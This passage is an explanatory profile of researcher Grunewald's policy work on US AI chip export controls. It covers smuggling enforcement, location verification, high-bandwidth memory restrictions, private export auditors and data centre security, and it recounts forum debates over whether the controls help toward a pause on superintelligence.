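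They also replaced the registry with a simpler rule and drafted its legal text. Owners would have to tell BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved abroad within three months. If BIS counted each buyer separately, a shell company buying 30 chips a month would stay below the limit. A third proposal was for intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and share their findings with BIS. There is no clear public sign that the government has adopted either idea.

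Grunewald and Fist wanted to reward insiders who report violations. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and has paid $2.2 billion to 444 people. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for a similar programme on export controls in April 2025, but it is unclear what has happened to it since. Grunewald and Fist wanted Congress to go further than the bill and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. They thought foreigners should qualify too, because most violations probably happen abroad.

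They also urged Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026. They calculated that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties of about $58,000 a chip on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. But BIS would have to collect those penalties, which is hard when the violator is a shell company in Malaysia with no assets in the US. They wrote before Congress had decided on the request, and its outcome is also unclear.

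Location verification has come closest to becoming law. A trusted server outside China sends a chip a short message, or "ping", and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The reply has to come from the chip itself, or another machine could answer for it. The method is approximate, so it would have more trouble distinguishing places that are close together, such as northern Vietnam and southern China. Grunewald and Fist thought Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips with a software update. If a chip stopped answering, BIS would know which one was missing and who had sold it.

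Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, a month before the paper came out. It would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is weaker. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pings are now only one of several options, that the Commerce Department chooses among them, and that it has a year to act. Another option is "periodic" inspections, and Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips around before an inspector arrives. Fist and Grunewald proposed random, short-notice inspections in 2023 to prevent this.

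The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But in November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's own representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

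The act is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. If the final text keeps the committee's wording, the Commerce Department will decide whether chips have to answer pings.

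## What else does Grunewald work on, and why do they support export controls?

Catching smugglers matters less if China can make enough AI chips of its own. The number it can make depends largely on memory, which Grunewald wrote about in a February 2026 article with Raghav Akula, a 2025 policy fellow at IAPS.

### High-bandwidth memory

Each HBM stack consists of thin pieces of silicon, called dies, joined by tiny vertical wires. Factories make the stacks separately from the processor, so the US can restrict HBM without also restricting processors. In *High-Bandwidth Memory* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Grunewald and Akula note that HBM now accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. Three companies make 97% of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US.

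China's leading memory maker, CXMT, produces the second generation of HBM, which South Korean companies first made in 2016. It is trying to skip ahead to a version about three to four years behind theirs. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, therefore relies mostly on Samsung memory that it stockpiled before the US banned sales.

Grunewald and Akula's best guess, which they call highly uncertain, is that Chinese companies can make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. They assume that each chip uses eight stacks of HBM and that 70% of the finished chips work. The result is right only if "dies" means whole stacks (7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is about 610,000). A stack contains several dies, so if they meant single dies, the number of AI chips would be several times lower.

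By Grunewald and Akula's figures, the most damaging gap in the controls was the delay before they took effect. US officials signalled for nine months that restrictions were coming, then left a month between announcing them in December 2024 and enforcing them. Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during the nine months, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. Grunewald and Akula calculate that this is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips if every chip works. If 70% work, as they assume elsewhere, the total is about 1.1 million, which is still nearly two years of production at the rate they expect for 2026.

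The controls on machines that make memory have gaps too. The December 2024 rules apply to almost all chip-making machines from outside China, but they exempt companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with similar controls of their own. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Chinese manufacturers can use these to print finer circuits by going over each layer several times, though this is slow and causes more defects. The controls also leave out equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked memory chips that makes the stack thinner and will probably be needed for future generations of HBM.

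CXMT itself stayed off the Entity List after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. According to one analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT probably has enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027.

Some companies also found a way to export the memory itself. The rules covered memory stacks sold separately but not stacks already attached to a processor, so several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple processors, and buyers in China could then remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks this has stopped, because those companies' revenues have returned to normal.

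Grunewald and Akula want BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List, consider restricting hybrid bonding equipment, and warn packaging companies to watch for memory that is easy to remove. They want the Netherlands to stop servicing the lithography machines already in China. They also want BIS to issue future controls with almost no notice, even if that means less support from allies. This conflicts with the rest of their plan, much of which needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation. As a last resort they would revoke Japan's exemption, but they don't discuss how Japan might respond.

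They also asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by 60%, to $303 million. Congress approved a 23% increase for fiscal year 2026, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The article briefly discusses the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let China buy. According to IAPS's unsigned memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the rule that followed initially let exporters sell China up to about 900,000 of these chips or their equivalents. Each H200 has memory built in, so Chinese companies get better memory without importing memory stacks separately. The administration hopes that companies with access to Nvidia's chips won't buy Huawei's. Grunewald and Akula reply that this strategy needs strong HBM controls, which limit how many advanced chips Huawei can make. But if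 those controls already hold Huawei back, there is less reason to sell H200s to compete with it.

### Export auditors

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on where goods have ended up, for millions of controlled items. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes handing much of this work to private companies. IAPS credits Grunewald as a co-author and lists him and a colleague, Onni Aarne, as contacts.

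Under the proposal, a company importing AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would draw up an inspection plan for BIS to approve, visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. It would report any signs of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, chip manufacturers and start-ups could all apply, and would compete on price. BIS could require an audit as a condition of a licence, or waive the licence for buyers who use an approved auditor.

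The main attraction is that the number of inspections would grow with the market instead of with BIS's budget. Grunewald and co-authors estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months, and that running it would take 6 to 14 staff.

They also estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Inspectors would have to visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost. That is roughly $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for a visit to a data centre abroad, but even at ten times the price the programme would add only 0.05% to the cost of the chips.

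Inspections are probably less effective at small sites than the 95% figure suggests. Seventy inspections a month is 420 in six months. If the chance of a visit were proportional to the number of chips, a site with 1,000 of the million chips would have about a one-in-three chance of a visit in that time, and a site with 100 chips about 4%. A smuggler using many small shell companies would have good odds of avoiding inspection. BIS could fix this by requiring more visits to small or new buyers, but that would cost more.

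A bigger problem is that an importer planning to divert chips will look for a lenient auditor, and auditors who compete for customers have some reason to be lenient. BIS could penalise an auditor for not carrying out its plan, but an auditor can follow its plan and still not look very hard. Letting manufacturers do audits adds another conflict of interest, since Nvidia would be checking its own customers. BIS could reduce these risks by assigning auditors at random or reinspecting some sites itself, though reinspection would use staff time that the proposal is meant to save.

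### The Substrate and data centre security

Grunewald and Aarne also write for The Substrate, which Grunewald edits. Reletter's catalogue entry for The Substrate lists three other writers, Hamish Low, Dave Banerjee and Maxwell K. Roberts, all of IAPS. In spring 2026, The Substrate was publishing about twice a week. One post opens with the Super Micro case and proposes that BIS use AI to enforce its controls. Another, on Chinese progress in etching machines for memory, begins a series on the equipment China needs to make its own HBM. The entry doesn't list each post's author, so it isn't clear which are Grunewald's.

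Grunewald's work on data centre security addresses one way around the chip controls, which is stealing trained AI models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a country that steals it needs only enough chips to run it, not the chips that trained it. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on input from 21 security experts, Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich conclude that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by capable states such as China.

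The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps defenders. A spy can't memorise them, as they could an idea, and copying that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard. Grunewald and Gershovich worry more about attacks that few people study, such as measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out its encryption keys, or tampering with cables and cooling equipment before anyone installs them.

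They recommend creating a security standard for AI data centres, since none exists, and publicly funding research on defences. They also want AI companies to share information about breaches with governments. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Finally, they recommend ending purchases of key components from China, which would reduce the risk of tampering but further separate the two countries' industries.

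### Grunewald's reasons for supporting the controls

In their article on memory, Grunewald and Akula justify export controls on national security grounds. Grunewald gave rather different reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes for himself rather than for IAPS. Prompted by the decision on H200s, alesziegler asked in *alesziegler's quick takes* why so many people thought easing the controls was bad for humanity, and argued that easing them was probably good.

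The argument starts from the possibility that someone will soon build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. alesziegler thinks that in that case the world should pause AI development at once, and that rivalry between the US and China is perhaps the biggest obstacle. Building trust would help, and hostile measures aimed at AI reduce it. On this view, controls make sense only if you are very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and less confident about a Chinese one. alesziegler called that confidence "wholly unfounded".

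alesziegler was less sure of a second argument, for the case where superintelligence is far off. Governments avoid wars of aggression partly because aggressors become pariahs, and other countries restrict their trade. If the US imposes such restrictions on a country that hasn't attacked anyone, that country has less to lose by attacking.

Grunewald replied in 2026 that if a joint pause were the only goal, easing the controls might or might not be the best option, and that he could see one-sided concessions doing harm. But he guessed that most supporters of the controls thought a pause very unlikely, undesirable or both, and wanted the controls for the effects they would have without a pause.

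Grunewald gave three ways export controls might help. A larger lead would give the US more time and resources, which he hoped it would spend on safety. He also thought that superintelligence would probably be safer if it were built in the US. Finally, he thought that US values were better and that AI systems would probably reflect them, giving the example of "Claude versus Grok".

The first reason depends on the US choosing to use its lead for safety, and Grunewald's aside suggests he knows it might not. His example for the third reason is odd, because Claude and Grok are both American. It may show that an AI's values depend on its developer, but if so, an American lead would not guarantee good values.

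### Would easing the controls help to win a pause?

Another commenter, who works on export control policy, answered alesziegler more forcefully, arguing that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so the US should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty. The commenter also thought that the diplomatic damage from the controls was already done, and that lifting them wouldn't win back China's trust.

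alesziegler replied that a deal needs both leverage and trust, and that trust is the scarcer of the two. The US is powerful enough to have plenty of leverage anyway, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration wanted to use the controls to win a pause. Reversing a hostile act also restores some trust, even if not all of it. China and the US fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 they had normal trade relations.

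The claim that the US has already suffered the downsides of export controls is a reasonable defence of existing controls, but not of new ones, such as the restrictions on CXMT that Grunewald and Akula propose.

alesziegler wanted the US to offer negotiations first and to try to crush China's AI industry only if China refused. Grunewald thought a president might be able to follow that order, but that everyone else has to allow for several strategies going on at once, pursued by people who disagree. He also thought that waiting for a better political moment would be costly.

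He then described what he saw as the two main disagreements, using scenarios by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In Plan A, countries reach an agreement. In Plan B, the US secures a lead and uses it for safety. In Plan C, a leading company does this largely on its own. Grunewald thought Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A and that the controls help with both. He also thought easing the controls unilaterally was unlikely to make Plan A much more probable. alesziegler agreed only that the controls help with Plan B, didn't think Plans B and C were much more likely than Plan A, and feared that the controls might "poison the well" for negotiations.

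Later, alesziegler added an argument that is harder to answer. He argued that China is unlikely to accept permanent second place, so any deal would have to set the same limit for both countries. The further ahead the US is, the more it gives up by agreeing to such a limit. Controls may therefore make China more willing to sign and the US less willing. This remains untested. The US eased its rules in January 2026, but none of its conditions concerned the pace of AI development.

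Grunewald had already defended the controls on the forum around mid-2023, in a thread about Jacob Davis's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*. Davis blamed people concerned with the long-term future for the October 2022 controls, which he said had damaged global supply chains and failed to slow Chinese AI. Grunewald answered that China made at most about 10% of the world's chips, that most chip factories had spare capacity, and that memory makers' profits had fallen because of an ordinary downturn. He also noted that Davis blamed the controls for both a shortage and a glut.

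He did agree with Davis about rising tension between China and the West, which he called "fairly concerning". He acknowledged this drawback more openly in 2023 than in the article on memory, which treats diplomacy mainly as an obstacle to stricter rules. In 2023 he also judged the controls on chip-making equipment "tentatively pretty successful". The article is much less positive about them, describing stockpiled machines and exempted suppliers.

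### Lost markets, self-reliance and efficient models

Critics outside the forum mostly argue that the controls don't work or cost too much. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls needlessly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. It relies partly on the claim that AI progress has plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have disproved, but the concern about markets doesn't depend on that claim. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains the Trump administration's argument that strict controls will hand China's market to Huawei as soon as Huawei has a good enough alternative.

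Grunewald's work on memory is a fairly good answer for the next few years, because Huawei can't take over a market without making enough chips to supply it. It is less informative about later years. According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a forum post by Hwang (2026), a Canadian government economist, domestic chips may provide 30% to 40% of China's AI computing power in 2026, up from under 10% in 2024.

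That growth fits the objection that controls push China to become self-reliant sooner. Chinese companies now make their own advanced lithography machines, but they plan only about 5 this year and 20 next year, while ASML, the Dutch market leader, shipped 131 comparable machines last year. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that the Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts, mostly from Japan. Domestic equipment typically makes up only 15% to 30% of the equipment in Chinese chip factories, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

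China wanted its own chip industry well before the 2022 export controls. In another forum comment, Grunewald cited the Made in China 2025 industrial plan as evidence that the state was already driving technological development. The controls may have made that ambition more urgent, but he hasn't estimated by how much.

A third objection is that better algorithms make chips less important. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an expert comment on Wired-Gov, argues that AI has outgrown a "hardware-centric approach". Grunewald thought in 2023 that computing power was unlikely to become less important, at least for the most advanced models. Efficient methods also help whoever has more chips, so they don't remove an American advantage. But they let China reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, and if that level is already dangerous, the controls can only delay the danger.

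Hwang complains that economists have had too little say. The controls raise the price of chips in China, which makes smuggling more profitable. He wants to use an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others, to trace how a restriction on chips affects cloud providers, AI developers and their customers. Grunewald replied that he was "kind of skeptical" that enough data exists. Little is known about which Chinese companies rent which chips, how easily buyers switch to alternatives, or how many chips smugglers bring in. Hwang had relied on Grunewald and Fist's estimate of the number of smuggled chips.
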